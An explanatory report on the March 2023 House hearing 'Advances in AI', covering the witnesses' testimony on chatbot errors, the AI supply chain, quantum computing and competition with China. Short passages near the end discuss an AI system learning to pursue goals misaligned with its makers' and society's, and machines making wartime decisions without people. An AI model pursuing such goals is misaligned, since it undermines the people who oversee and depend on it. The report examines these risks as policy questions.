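# The March 2023 House Hearing "Advances in AI: Are We Ready for a Tech Revolution?"

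## How the hearing came about and how it opened

On the afternoon of March 8, 2023, a US House subcommittee held a hearing titled "Advances in AI: Are We Ready for a Tech Revolution?" Nancy Mace, a Republican from South Carolina, chaired it, and Gerald Connolly of Virginia was the ranking member, the senior Democrat. The four witnesses were Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; Aleksander Mądry of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); Scott Crowder of IBM; and Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy. In the official transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in AI* (2023), Mace calls it the first House hearing on AI "this Congress", meaning the 118th, which had begun in January. The House had held hearings on AI in earlier Congresses. According to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), that committee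 heard witnesses in June 2019 including the policy director of OpenAI, then a little-known research company, and had already held two AI hearings in the Congress before that.

Much of the discussion of AI in 2023 concerned generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video. Other kinds of AI mostly analyze existing data, for instance to find fraudulent payments in a bank's records. *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (Schmidt, 2023) makes the same distinction. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, runs on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given a question, the model calculates which words are likely to follow, adds a little text, and repeats this step until the answer is complete. A fluent answer can still be wrong, because likely text is not always true. Schmidt told the subcommittee that very big models, costing $100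 million or $200 million to build, seem to acquire abilities that nobody planned, and that their makers "don't know exactly what they know".

### Why Congress was paying attention

OpenAI released ChatGPT free to the public on November 30, 2022, fourteen weeks before the hearing. The investment bank UBS estimated that it had 57 million users by the end of December and about 100 million monthly users by the end of January, according to ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023). Pokémon GO probably grew faster, although journalists widely called ChatGPT's growth the fastest of any consumer application in history. Korzekwa (2023) checked the journalists' claim in *How popular is ChatGPT?* a few days before the hearing and rejected it because of Pokémon GO, but still considered ChatGPT an outlier. Schmidt told members that ChatGPT had reached a million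 users in five days. The only source Korzekwa could find for that figure was a tweet by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had an interest in promoting the product. Korzekwa saw no strong reason to doubt it.

Altman visited Capitol Hill in January and met several Democrats, among them Senators Mark Warner, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal. Reuters' *As ChatGPT's popularity explodes, U.S. lawmakers take an interest* (2023) describes their concerns. Wyden pressed Altman about bias that could lead to discrimination in housing or jobs. A lawyer who advised on AI liability expected hostile states to use such systems to produce false information on a scale no human staff could match. The voters who contacted one congressional office about ChatGPT, however, were mainly educators worried about cheating, and schools in New York and Seattle had already banned it. Representative Ted Lieu, a California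 Democrat, went further than most of his colleagues and called in the *New York Times* for a federal agency to regulate AI.

### A new subcommittee and what it could do

The House subcommittee that held the hearing was only weeks old. After Republicans took control of the chamber, James Comer of Kentucky, the new chairman of the Committee on Oversight and Accountability, split its Government Operations subcommittee in two. One half became the Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation, with Connolly as ranking member. Federal News Network, which obtained a draft of the plan, noted that the committee had once had a separate technology subcommittee, under the Texas Republican Will Hurd, until Connolly folded it into Government Operations four years earlier.

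The draft gave the new panel authority over cybersecurity and privacy, the federal government's management of its own information technology, and procurement. That authority covers how agencies buy and run AI systems, but applies much less directly to the companies that build them. Mace read the mandate broadly. When she became chair, she named AI, quantum computing and blockchain as technologies to study, MeriTalk reported. The March hearing was the subcommittee's first.

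The subcommittee had eight Republicans and six Democrats. The Republicans were Mace, William Timmons, Tim Burchett, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Anna Paulina Luna, Chuck Edwards, Nick Langworthy and Eric Burlison. The Democrats were Connolly, Ro Khanna, Stephen Lynch, Kweisi Mfume, Jimmy Gomez and Jared Moskowitz. Every member except Moskowitz attended the hearing.

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024) defines oversight as Congress's review of how the executive branch carries out public policy. A committee can call witnesses, question them under oath and put their answers on the public record. Almost every House committee lets its chair compel testimony by subpoena. The inquiry must fall within the committee's jurisdiction and serve a valid legislative purpose. A hearing cannot make law or order a company to change a product. The Congressional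 Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) notes that no rule requires members to draft a bill from what they have heard.

The March hearing was unusual for its type. Members were trying to learn about a technology before deciding what, if anything, to do about it, rather than examining a particular federal program, and no agency official testified. In the House Oversight Committee's announcement, *Mace Announces Hearing Exploring Risks and Rewards Posed by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Mace said she wanted "guardrails" for the social, moral and ethical problems of AI, but she did not say whether she meant laws or something less binding. She also wanted to be sure that "government overreach and inaction" would not stifle innovation.

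### The witnesses

That announcement, six days before the hearing, named only Mądry, Schmidt and Crowder. The House Oversight Committee's hearing page, also titled *Advances in AI* (2023), labels Hickok the minority witness, meaning that the party that does not control the chamber invited her. House rules entitle the minority to call its own witnesses on at least one day of any hearing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025), the minority rarely has to invoke the rule, because the majority usually agrees to invite someone after the two staffs negotiate.

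Schmidt appeared as chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit he founded in 2021 to advise on American competitiveness in AI and other new technologies. He had earlier chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created and which delivered its final report in March 2021. He also came from the technology industry, and later that afternoon he thanked members "on behalf of the whole industry" for the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories.

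Mądry, a professor of computing, directed MIT's Center for Deployable Machine Learning and worked on making AI systems reliable and secure. He had no product to defend, though university researchers like him stood to gain from the public computing resource that Connolly and Schmidt favored.

Crowder was a vice president at IBM, where he led the effort to turn quantum computers into a business. These machines use the physics of very small particles to work on certain problems that ordinary computers can't solve. He wanted the federal government to spend more on quantum research, and IBM had already deployed more than 60 quantum systems.

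Hickok was chair and research director of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which trains policy specialists and publishes an index of AI policies in 75 countries. She had come to the subject through her work at Bank of America Merrill Lynch, where she was in charge of the technology the bank used to recruit staff worldwide. In *Merve Hickok Testimony*, Hickok (2023) wrote that such tools can reject applicants for reasons unrelated to the job.

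### The Senate got there first

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs had opened its own AI hearing at 10 a.m. that day, led by Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat. "They beat us by four hours," Mace said of the Senate. The witnesses there were Alexandra Reeve Givens, president of the Center for Democracy and Technology; Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University; and Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation. Peters raised many of the subjects that came up in the House that afternoon, including opaque systems, biased results, deepfakes, jobs and competition with China.

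The morning went less smoothly because of a dispute over a minority witness. Ron Johnson, the Wisconsin Republican standing in as ranking member, wanted the psychologist and author Jordan Peterson to testify by video. In the transcript, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Peters replies that Republicans had a month to propose someone and sent Peterson's name at 8 p.m. on the Friday before. He adds that they knew witnesses had to appear in person after an interview with staff. Johnson called this a pretext, suspected "some kind of ideological reason", and spent his opening statement reading from Peterson's written testimony. He announced that no Republicans would attend, although the record lists him and Rick Scott of Florida as present. Peters offered Peterson a place at a later hearing.

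At the House hearing, Connolly began by thanking Mace for consulting him on the subcommittee's agenda. Mace answered that cybersecurity was one of the few areas where Congress had managed to be "bipartisan and not crazy".

### Two statements by ChatGPT

Mace's opening statement was about as bland as most. She said that generative models were exciting but raised ethical concerns, that government, industry and academia should work together, and that AI could make agencies more efficient but could also automate jobs and invade privacy. She then told the room that ChatGPT had written the statement, but did not say what she had asked it to write.

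Mace told the hearing, "Every single word up until this sentence was generated entirely by ChatGPT." This was nearly true, but her speech differed in small ways from the prepared text, which the House Oversight Committee published in *Mace Delivers Opening Statement Written by ChatGPT at AI Hearing* (2023). She called AI a topic "which many of us here today are extremely passionate about", a phrase that is not in the draft. She changed "beneficial to society" to beneficial to "all of society", and said she looked forward to working with colleagues "on both sides of the aisle" rather than colleagues on the committee. She also improvised the line revealing ChatGPT's role and left out a scripted warning to people who think AI will not affect them.

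The ChatGPT draft that Mace read out called for "a clear legal framework to hold companies accountable" for what their AI systems do. This was a firmer commitment to regulation than anything in her own announcement the week before, in which she worried about overreach. The committee's press release named ChatGPT as the writer in its headline but still attributed the position to her, describing the legal framework as a need that Mace had "highlighted".

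Mace believed that hers was the first opening statement at a hearing to be written by an AI model. She credited Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, with an earlier AI-written speech on the House floor. On January 25, six weeks before the hearing, Auchincloss had read two short paragraphs by ChatGPT in support of a bill for a joint US-Israel AI center. In *ChatGPT goes to Washington* (2023), an Associated Press story that his office reposted, he says he asked for 100 words and refined the prompt several times. His staff thought it was the first AI-written speech in Congress. On January 26, Lieu introduced a resolution that ChatGPT had drafted from a two-sentence prompt, according to Roll Call's *Lieu, Auchincloss boldly go where AI so far has not* (2023).

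Neither of those was a hearing statement, so Mace's claim fits the known record. It can't be proved, since a staff member could have used ChatGPT earlier without disclosing it. Auchincloss was willing to bet that none of the dozen or so colleagues on the floor had noticed anything about his speech. Ten weeks after Mace, Senator Blumenthal opened a hearing with a statement written by ChatGPT and read by an AI copy of his voice, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Writes US Senator's Opening Statement for AI Hearing* (2023).

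Schmidt had used the same device in his written testimony, and more openly. Near the middle, he explained that he had asked ChatGPT for a 1,000-word "congressional opening statement on generative AI" written "in the voice of former Google CEO Eric Schmidt". He included the result in italics and stated that he had not drafted it. It was about 740 words long, slightly longer than the text he had written himself. He judged it "mostly – though not perfectly – accurate" and found the imitation of his voice "remarkably convincing".

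He did not say where it went wrong, but some of the mistakes are visible. The draft addresses a "Chairman", and it twice observes that with great power comes great responsibility. It describes other forms of AI as following "predefined rules", which is wrong for most modern systems, since they too learn from data. The larger failure is that it never mentions China or national security. When Schmidt spoke for himself that afternoon, he called beating China "my primary focus". The draft reproduces his manner and résumé, but its opinions are generic. It favors transparency, ethics, inclusion and cooperation between government, industry and civil society, which is close to what ChatGPT had written for Mace.

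### Connolly's opening

Connolly's statement was conventional and contained more policy. He wanted the government to fund AI research and regulate the results. To support the case for funding, he cited the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, which had built ARPANET, the network that grew into the internet. He also credited DARPA with the Global Positioning System, unmanned vehicles and the beginnings of cloud computing, and argued that AI would need the same kind of federal investment.

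He had in mind a federal task force's January 2023 recommendation to create a national AI research resource. This shared infrastructure would give more researchers access to what AI work requires, at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. The transcript garbles the task force's name, but Connolly (2023) gives it correctly in his prepared text, *Opening Statement*, as the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force.

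Connolly cited a National Bureau of Economic Research report's estimate that AI could save the American healthcare industry more than $360 billion a year. He also listed harms, including deepfakes, the theft of financial data and national intelligence, and job losses among workers without a college education.

Connolly's best example was medical. Machine learning finds patterns in samples, so a system might use thousands of lung images to help doctors understand pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. If all the images came from one part of the population, the system would learn what the disease looks like in those patients, and doctors might then apply its findings to people from other groups. This could happen without anyone intending harm, and the tool could still perform well in every test that drew on the same group. "Equity is accuracy," Connolly said, meaning that a dataset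 that leaves people out will give wrong answers about them.

He asked the subcommittee to begin work that day on a "flexible and robust framework", particularly for the government's own use of AI, which fell most clearly within the subcommittee's jurisdiction. He also reminded members that he, Mace and Khanna had already passed the Quantum Computing Cybersecurity Preparedness Act together. That law, signed a few months earlier, encouraged federal agencies to adopt post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist attack by quantum computers.

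## What the four witnesses testified

Mace gave each witness five minutes and told them that members had read their written statements. Their spoken testimony sometimes differed from those statements. Mądry's statement ran to about a dozen pages, and much of his best material never came up at the hearing. Schmidt said a good deal that wasn't in his written statement.

### Schmidt's before and after

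Schmidt said that in 50 years of working on technology he had never seen anything happen so fast. He called the moment "a clear demarcation: A before and an after." He thought people were entering a new epoch, comparable to the Age of Reason, which he traced to the printing press and the Reformation. (The transcript prints "epic", which Mace repeated, but Schmidt plainly meant "epoch".) He said people would now work alongside "nonhuman intelligences", and he didn't think they would ever go back.

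His evidence did not fully support the claim. He said he was used to hype cycles but that this one was real, because "enormous amounts of money are being raised" to build the systems. That funding shows that investors believe in the technology, but investors can be wrong. They also put large sums into internet companies in the late 1990s, and many of those companies collapsed.

Schmidt had a better argument in the unplanned abilities of very large models, which he described with two technical terms. An emergent property is an ability that small models lack but that appears in much larger models built the same way. A capability overhang usually means abilities that an existing model has but that nobody has found or used. Schmidt conflated the terms, although they create different problems. Emergence makes it hard to predict what the next model will do, while an overhang means that a model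 already on sale may do things its maker never tested. He gave no example of either. A month later, Fortune (2023) quoted him again on large models and their "emergent behavior we don't understand".

Mądry said ChatGPT cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and run, but warned that this figure came from unofficial estimates. Schmidt gave a roughly similar figure for large models.

### Three principles and two ways to read them

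Schmidt offered Congress three principles. Platforms should know where their content came from. They should know who their users are, even if they don't reveal identities to other users. They should also publish their algorithms and be held accountable for following them. He hoped that knowing the origin of content would help against misinformation and "Russian actors", and he feared that full anonymity would let foreign governments mount attacks.

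Schmidt worded the third principle differently in his written statement and his spoken testimony. In the written statement, he applied it to a site's algorithms "for promoting and choosing content". At the hearing, he said that "these systems have to publish how their algorithms work". He had just been talking about large language models, so a listener could easily have thought he meant ChatGPT.

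For a social media company, the rule would cover the software that decides which posts each person sees. The company would have to disclose what the software rewards, such as shares or viewing time, and an outside auditor could compare that disclosure with what users see. This would be difficult because ranking software also learns from data, but the company's engineers choose its goals and can write them down.

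Applied to ChatGPT, the same words would require a full account of how the model arrives at a particular answer. OpenAI could publish its training method, data and test results, but it could not publish that account because nobody had one. Schmidt had said much the same a minute or two earlier. A workable law for AI models would have to hold companies to something else, perhaps their test results or stated limits on what a model will do.

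The other two principles also apply differently to chatbots. A social network would have to trace material that strangers upload, while a chatbot's maker already knows where the answers come from and would only need to mark them so that others could tell. To know its users, the maker would have to check the identity of customers rather than of people who post.

Schmidt probably meant social media platforms. He introduced the principles by asking what to do about "how people interact with the platforms", and two months later he published an essay on social media with the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Haidt describes their proposals in *AI Will Soon Make Social Media Much More Harmful to Liberal Democracy*. They included authenticating all users, marking AI-generated audio and images, and opening platforms' data to users, officials and researchers. Schmidt and Haidt worked through the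 ideas with Mądry, among others. MeriTalk, however, reported the three principles as rules for "AI platforms".

If platforms checked identities, a whistleblower might stay anonymous to other users but would still have to trust the platform with a real name. *Why Haidt and Schmidt's Proposed Social Media Reforms Are Insufficient*, a reply on Haidt's site, recommends focusing on accountability rather than identity.

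Schmidt also asked for the national research resource that Connolly had praised, more technical staff in government, and joint work with other democracies. He ended by talking about the need to beat China, which his written statement never names.

### Mądry on machines that sound human

Mądry described AI as "a simple computation executed at impressive scale", whereas Schmidt spoke of nonhuman intelligences. Mądry attributed the new tools' rapid spread to two things, neither of them a new scientific principle.

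People can use ChatGPT in plain language, without any training in AI. Someone who wants a memo about a hiring meeting, or an email complaining to a vendor about a suitcase, can ask for it in the words they would use with a human assistant.

The other was scale. Mądry (2023), in *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, illustrated next-word prediction with two examples. After "Once upon a time, in a land far far", the model suggests "away", and after a question about the capital of France, it suggests "Paris". Many earlier systems used the same method, but a system like ChatGPT trains on far more text, at least 160 times all of Wikipedia, and uses a far larger model. The model has hundreds of billions of parameters, which Mądry compared to knobs. These are numbers that the training process adjusts until the model's guesses fit the text.

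This method also helps to explain some strange mistakes. Mądry reported that when asked which weighs more, a pound of feathers or two pounds of gold, ChatGPT answered that they weigh the same. That is the answer to a well-known riddle about a pound of each. The riddle appears many times in the training text, so the model probably repeated its answer.

In Mądry's other example, a user asked how many countries begin with the letter V. ChatGPT said there were none, although Vietnam and Venezuela both do. Asked to confirm, it replied that it was sure, and added that a new country might have come into existence since its training data ended in September 2021. The confident, reasonable-sounding prose worried Mądry because people tend to believe an answer that sounds like an expert's.

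Both errors came from the early 2023 version of ChatGPT, and Mądry expected such mistakes to become less common. He did not think that would solve the problem, because people who trust a system blindly are unprepared when it fails and may get worse at working things out for themselves. He wanted policymakers, engineers and schools to help users check AI answers.

Mądry also warned lawmakers that it was "misguided" to hold a chatbot to the same rule as a human decision-maker by simply asking it for its reasons, since even experts didn't understand exactly why ChatGPT produced what it did. The law sometimes requires people who make decisions about others to explain them. For example, if a manager turns down an applicant, an investigator can ask the manager why.

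His account of how the model works shows why its explanations of its own decisions may be wrong. Suppose a hiring system gives an applicant a low score because of the school on her résumé. If someone asks it to explain the score, it writes a likely answer, which might be that she lacks relevant experience, since that is a common reason for rejecting people. The explanation would be plausible, but nothing in the method guarantees that it describes the calculation that produced the score. An employer could file it as proof of a fair decision without learning why the applicant scored low.

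People also give false reasons for their choices, sometimes without knowing it, so the contrast with human managers is less sharp than Mądry suggested. But investigators have long tested human explanations, and in 2023 they had little experience doing so with chatbots. Mądry wanted a new technical and legal framework for AI decisions. He said researchers were still developing one, but he didn't say what it should contain.

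### The AI supply chain

Mądry's most original point was about how companies assemble AI products, which he thought people would miss if they looked only at ChatGPT and its users.

Mądry wrote that a company that wants AI to help with hiring is unlikely to build a system from scratch. It will probably combine several tools from other firms, perhaps one that turns recorded interviews into text, one that summarizes them and one that picks out key facts. Those firms may have built their tools on products from still other firms. The chain starts "upstream" with a base model such as GPT, the model behind ChatGPT. Few companies can afford to develop a base model, but many can build on one, and Mądry counted more than 900 organizations already using OpenAI's models in their work. Coca-Cola, Spotify and Snap had announced plans to do so in a single week that February.

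Mądry asked members to imagine a base model biased against graduates of a particular high school. The cause might be a data collection error, a training problem or the prejudice of the people who built it. Every hiring product built on that model would probably inherit the flaw. Graduates can apply elsewhere if one employer is prejudiced against their school, but if most employers use products with the same base model, they will meet the same prejudice at most places they apply, and each employer will see only its own rejections. Mądry saw a similar danger in finance, where many institutions relying on one model for investment analysis might all make the same move at once.

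He also asked what would happen if a base model suddenly went offline, but he didn't answer the question. In the hiring example, the transcription and summary tools would stop working, and the hiring product would then fail too. This could happen to thousands of employers at once, including some who didn't know that their software depended on the model.

If the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the laws against job discrimination, finds that the company's hiring is discriminatory, it may be unclear who is to blame. Mądry listed the parties who might be responsible: the employer, the firm that sold the hiring tool, whoever assembled the data, and the developer of the base model. The employer is the obvious choice because it did the hiring, but it may be the least able to find or fix the fault. The base model's developer might be able to fix it but may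 never have heard of the employer. Mądry feared cases in which the product fails "despite everyone involved fulfilling their duty of care", which would leave the rejected applicant harmed and nobody clearly liable.

Programmers have built ordinary software in layers for decades. The author of a payroll program can use someone else's database without knowing how it works inside, provided that it returns the right records. Mądry gave three reasons why AI is less suited to this, and he put them only in his written statement:

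- **AI systems are not modular.** Connecting two of them can change how each one behaves, in ways that are hard to predict. A summary tool might work well for human readers, for instance, but leave out details that a screening tool needs.
- **Their data may overlap without anyone noticing.** An employer might use one tool to check another and take comfort when they agree. If both learned from the same text, they may simply be making the same mistake.
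- **They come without performance guarantees.** Nobody had a reliable way to certify that even the largest models would perform as promised, so a company that builds on one can't be sure what it is relying on.

The examples here are illustrations, and Mądry did not cite experiments that measured how often layered AI fails. A bug in a widely used component can also cause widespread problems in ordinary software. The difference is partly one of degree, but engineers can usually trace an ordinary software bug to a line of code. Mądry noted that experts could not explain how a single AI system reaches its conclusions, and that stacking several systems makes their conclusions much harder to explain.

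He concluded that regulation which ignores the supply chain seems "destined for failure". He didn't offer a plan, but asked whether every company in the chain should have to meet set specifications or tell the others how it designed its product. He told members that the few companies upstream would gain control over where, when and how everyone else uses AI. MIT News' *MIT professor to Congress* gave the supply chain about as much space as the rest of his prepared remarks combined.

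### Crowder's case for quantum computing

Crowder testified about quantum computing. He said that ordinary computers, however large, will never be able to solve some problems, because the work multiplies as the problem grows. He thought quantum computers might solve some of these problems and could also help AI by finding patterns in data in a different way. An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 until someone measures them.

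Crowder's main example of a use for quantum computing was fraud detection. He said a quantum program might catch more fraud while stopping fewer legitimate payments, and a bank could use it alone or with ordinary AI. He also mentioned research projects at Boeing, on materials for airplane wings, and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. He said only that quantum methods "may be better", and admitted under questioning that nobody had yet shown a practical advantage over ordinary computers.

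IBM's first quantum computer on the cloud, launched seven years before the hearing, had five qubits. By March 2023 the company had systems with more than 400. Crowder said that if IBM kept to its roadmap, it would have 4,000-qubit systems by the middle of the decade and would demonstrate "the first practical use of quantum computing". Qubit count is an incomplete measure of progress because qubits are prone to error, and a larger machine with too many errors may be no more useful than a smaller one.

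Crowder then asked for funding. The National Quantum Initiative, a federal research program that Congress created in 2018, had begun as one of the leading public investments in the field. Crowder's written *Opening Statement* (2023) puts its funding at $1.27 billion, while the transcript has him saying $1.7 billion. The written figure is almost certainly right, because the American Institute of Physics reported that the original House bill authorized $1.275 billion for the first half of the initiative. He compared this with more than $30 billion in planned public investment worldwide, half of it in China.

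The comparison makes the United States look further behind than it may have been, because it sets the opening budget of one American law against the plans of many governments, over periods that Crowder did not specify. IBM also stood to benefit from the extra research he wanted. Still, he had a practical reason to raise the subject that spring, since the authorization for several of the program's activities was about to expire, as Zhu told Congress later that year in *Quantum Computing* (2023). The authorization lapsed, and senators were still introducing a bill to renew the program in January 2026, according to The Quantum Insider's *Lawmakers Introduce National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization Act After Lapse* (2026).

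Crowder recommended that companies appoint a senior official for AI ethics and set up an ethics board to guide their strategy. IBM had done both. He also wanted shared practices for reducing bias and pointed to a 2021 framework from BSA, a software industry association. These guardrails were company practices, and a company that adopts them voluntarily can also drop them. Crowder said countries would need "an appropriate regulatory environment" but didn't describe one.

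### Hickok's answer

Hickok answered the question in the hearing's title, "My brief answer is no." She said the country lacked the laws, the public education and the expertise in government to manage such rapid change. She added that the United States was losing "AI-policy leadership", as the Center for AI and Digital Policy's page about the hearing words it. The transcript has "AI post leadership".

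Most of Hickok's examples involved systems that make or guide decisions about people, and the problems she described predate ChatGPT. Hiring software had put people with disabilities at a disadvantage, and health software had made inaccurate predictions for Black and brown patients. Women had received lower credit offers than men with the same assets. Police had arrested innocent people because of faulty facial recognition. She said that often neither the person affected nor the company using the system knew the basis for the result. Mądry made a similar point about explanations, but Hickok began with the people affected.

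Speaking on International Women's Day, Hickok described how harassers used deepfake pornography to silence women who spoke out about sexual violence. *Testimony and Statement for the Record* (Hickok, 2023) briefly lists examples of decision-making failures without case details or citations, so members could not easily judge how common such failures were. Her claim that Americans were more concerned than excited about AI also needed qualifying, because a footnote to her statement records that 45 percent of adults told the Pew Research Center they were equally concerned and excited.

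She argued that the two parties already agreed on the basics, citing Executive Order 13960, which Donald Trump signed in December 2020, and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the Biden White House published in October 2022. Trump's order (Federal Register, 2020) set nine principles for the government's use of AI, including accuracy, safety, transparency and regular monitoring, and required agencies to list their uses of AI and fix or retire any that broke the principles. The Biden document called for safe and effective systems, fair treatment, privacy and a human alternative to automated decisions. Biden had separately asked for bipartisan legislation to hold companies accountable for their algorithms.

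The overlap was narrower than she suggested. Trump's order covered only federal agencies, and it exempted defense and national security systems. It placed no general duties on private companies, so a Republican could support the order and still oppose the legislation Biden wanted.

Hickok asked Congress for legislation that would require more transparency from AI systems, limit their bias and hold technology companies accountable. She called Lieu's proposed federal agency "a good starting point". She warned in writing that AI could amplify risks "to a catastrophic scale", so waiting for harm might mean acting too late. She also asked for more hearings with testimony from people whom facial recognition had misidentified or whom biased software had denied credit or work, since no such person testified that day.

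Some of her requests did not require new government power over private industry. She noted that the government spent heavily on AI research and buying technology but did not demand accountability for algorithms from the companies and researchers it paid. She wanted agencies to hire people from a range of disciplines who understood AI, and research to spread beyond "a handful of companies, campuses, and labs".

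She also urged the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for how federal agencies work, to proceed with its "long-delayed rulemaking" on agencies' use of AI. Trump's order had given OMB 180 days, until early June 2021, to publish a roadmap for its guidance. According to Courthouse News' *AI experts warn against abdicating regulation to Big Tech*, the AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to write the guidance. Hickok said that in March 2023 agencies still had no coordinated policy and the public had no proposed rules to comment on.

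## What members asked and how the witnesses answered

Ten members questioned the witnesses, for about five minutes each. Most of the time went to Schmidt. In the House Oversight Committee transcript, he answers nine of the ten members, while Hickok answers only Lynch and Gomez. She was able to answer Lynch only because Burchett, who was next, told Mace to let Lynch run over his time. Hickok had made the fullest case for new laws, so members did little to test that case. They also seldom asked one witness about another's answer, and several disagreements on the panel passed without comment.

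### Danger to humanity

Mace first asked Schmidt how to make AI safe without stifling innovation. Schmidt said conversations about AI always worried him because everyone pictures the Terminator films, in which intelligent machines try to wipe out humanity. "We are precisely not working on those things," he said. Mace replied, "Not yet." Schmidt accepted that qualification but thought it unlikely that anyone would work on them.

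She then asked Mądry whether AI could threaten humanity's existence or whether that was "just science fiction". He wasn't too worried about a Terminator scenario either. He feared something "more mundane but essentially very, very corrosive" and gave the example of social media, where software already decides what people see and serves goals that don't match society's. He thought companies might develop generative AI the same way, to maximize profit and win as many users as possible. Mace suggested that this would put the divisiveness of social media "on steroids", and Mądry agreed. He expected ChatGPT to become far more pervasive than social media, and he wondered whether children would learn to reason or just trust what it told them. In June, he told a Senate subcommittee that others had said enough about existential risk and that he would talk about how AI could erode the foundations of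 a working society.

Neither man gave much reason for dismissing the larger danger. Schmidt's answer was about what companies intend to build, but by his own account very large models acquire abilities that nobody planned, and one of those could be dangerous. The usual argument for existential risk supposes a very capable system pursuing a goal that its makers specified badly, and it doesn't require malicious robots. Schmidt came close to this argument later, when Mfume asked about faulty algorithms. He said he was "very concerned about a misalignment of interests", in which a person has one set of incentives, the computer has learned to pursue another, and society wants something else. He was talking about military decisions, and nobody connected the remark to Mace's question.

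Schmidt also warned Connolly that AI could help to generate "lots of bad viruses", and said he served on a commission that Congress had created to study the problem. A person who wanted to cause an epidemic could use AI that had no aims of its own. Hickok had warned in writing of catastrophic risk, and had urged members to hear from technical experts who saw "enormous dangers" in racing ahead with untested systems. No member asked her about either point. The subject came up again in April 2026 at a congressional roundtable that Timmons attended, where the talk "took a turn toward the existential", according to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026).

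### Criminals and copies

Burlison, who had worked in healthcare technology, joked that he welcomed "our future overlords". He asked whether it was still possible to know who was using AI, since it needed so much expensive equipment. He doubted that a Nigerian criminal syndicate had it yet.

Training a model is very expensive, but using the finished model to answer questions is much cheaper, and someone who has a copy can put it on a laptop. Schmidt told a member that he expected terrorists and other "bad actors" to take advantage of this.

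Burlison had a reasonable point, though. Criminals who lack a copy of a model have to use it through the company that runs it, which can watch for abuse and cut them off. Schmidt's warning applies once the developer has published the model or somebody has stolen a copy. The largest models of 2023 were also too big for an ordinary laptop, so his scenario fitted smaller models better.

Greene said scammers were already using AI to imitate the voices of people's relatives, calling in apparent distress and asking for money. She moved on to military questions before any witness could suggest what to do about it.

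### China and American values

Connolly asked how well China was doing in AI. Schmidt said that four or five American or British companies had extremely large language models and that the Chinese company Baidu had at least one. He said the largest non-corporate model belonged to Tsinghua University in Beijing. He called the competition a "national emergency" because AI could transform science, biology, semiconductors and much else. Connolly, who wanted more regulation than Schmidt did, fully agreed and compared the effort he had in mind to the race to the moon.

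Schmidt based his case for winning on values. He told Mace that if American scientists, companies and government invent the technology, the country "will get something pretty close to what we want". If another country invents it, people everywhere may learn and work with tools that reflect that country's values. He gave Greene a more practical reason: Congress can pass laws for systems built in the United States but not for those built in China.

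The practical version is stronger, but it only helps if Congress uses its power, and Connolly had already said he wouldn't count on that. The broader version depends on American companies building what Americans want. Schmidt praised the technology companies of the past 30 or 40 years as exporters of American values, but a few minutes later Mądry cited social media, a largely American product, as the mistake to avoid. Both could be right, since a company can spread free expression abroad and still do harm at home. In that case, an American victory would not be enough to give the public what it wants. Hickok saw danger in the contest itself and wrote of a "dangerous technology-fueled race with a foreign adversary".

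Burchett asked whether China had infiltrated American AI companies. Schmidt knew of no case but said one should assume that China had operatives "pretty much everywhere". He had considered whether the government could develop AI in secret at a single site, as the Manhattan Project did with the atomic bomb, and had concluded that it couldn't, because too many people around the world already understood the technology and knowledge was moving too quickly. He said the country would have to stay ahead and build strong defenses.

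Researchers publish their ideas, but advanced chips are physical goods that only a few companies can make, and a government can block their sale. Schmidt praised the Trump and Biden administrations for restricting China's access to chips and to the tools for making them. He was also glad that TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea were locating plants in the United States. Restrictions on chips can slow a rival that is training its own large models, but they do much less against someone who has obtained a finished model, for the reason Schmidt gave Burlison.

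Schmidt's answers to Greene about military AI were hard to reconcile. She had found a headline about him building "the Perfect AI War-Fighting Machine", and he assured her that the work was for the benefit of the United States. She said that was true only if it stayed in American hands, and Schmidt replied, "And it will be." But when she asked how to stop China from stealing military AI, he told her that the research ideas were public and that "we can't prevent China from getting it". He may have meant, though he didn't say so, that particular weapons could stay secret even if the science behind them could not.

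Quantum computers are easier to guard than AI models. Crowder told Burlison that IBM sold access to its quantum computers over the internet rather than selling the machines, which are so hard to calibrate that few people can keep them running. About 26 were available online, and IBM chose its partners and regions carefully. In answer to Burchett, Crowder said that quantum computers would eventually break much of the encryption now in use, and that an adversary could collect encrypted data today and read it later. Agencies therefore had reason to change their encryption well before quantum computers could break it.

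### A war lasting a millisecond

Burchett asked how AI would affect relations with China. Schmidt imagined a future war in which North Korea attacks the United States and China stops the fighting, all within one millisecond. He couldn't see how to build weapons and defenses reliable enough to run such a war without people. He called this "the ultimate threat of this technology" and said he had no good solution.

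An attack on computer networks could happen in a millisecond, but missiles take minutes to arrive. Schmidt didn't say which kind of attack he meant. At either speed, a country that waits for a human decision may lose if its enemy's systems act faster than people can, so both countries have a reason to let machines decide. A false alarm could then set off an exchange of attacks before anyone could check it.

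Mądry worried that something could go wrong while countries prepared for such a war, even if it never came. He said people have no good intuition about events that fast and no good way to make them safe.

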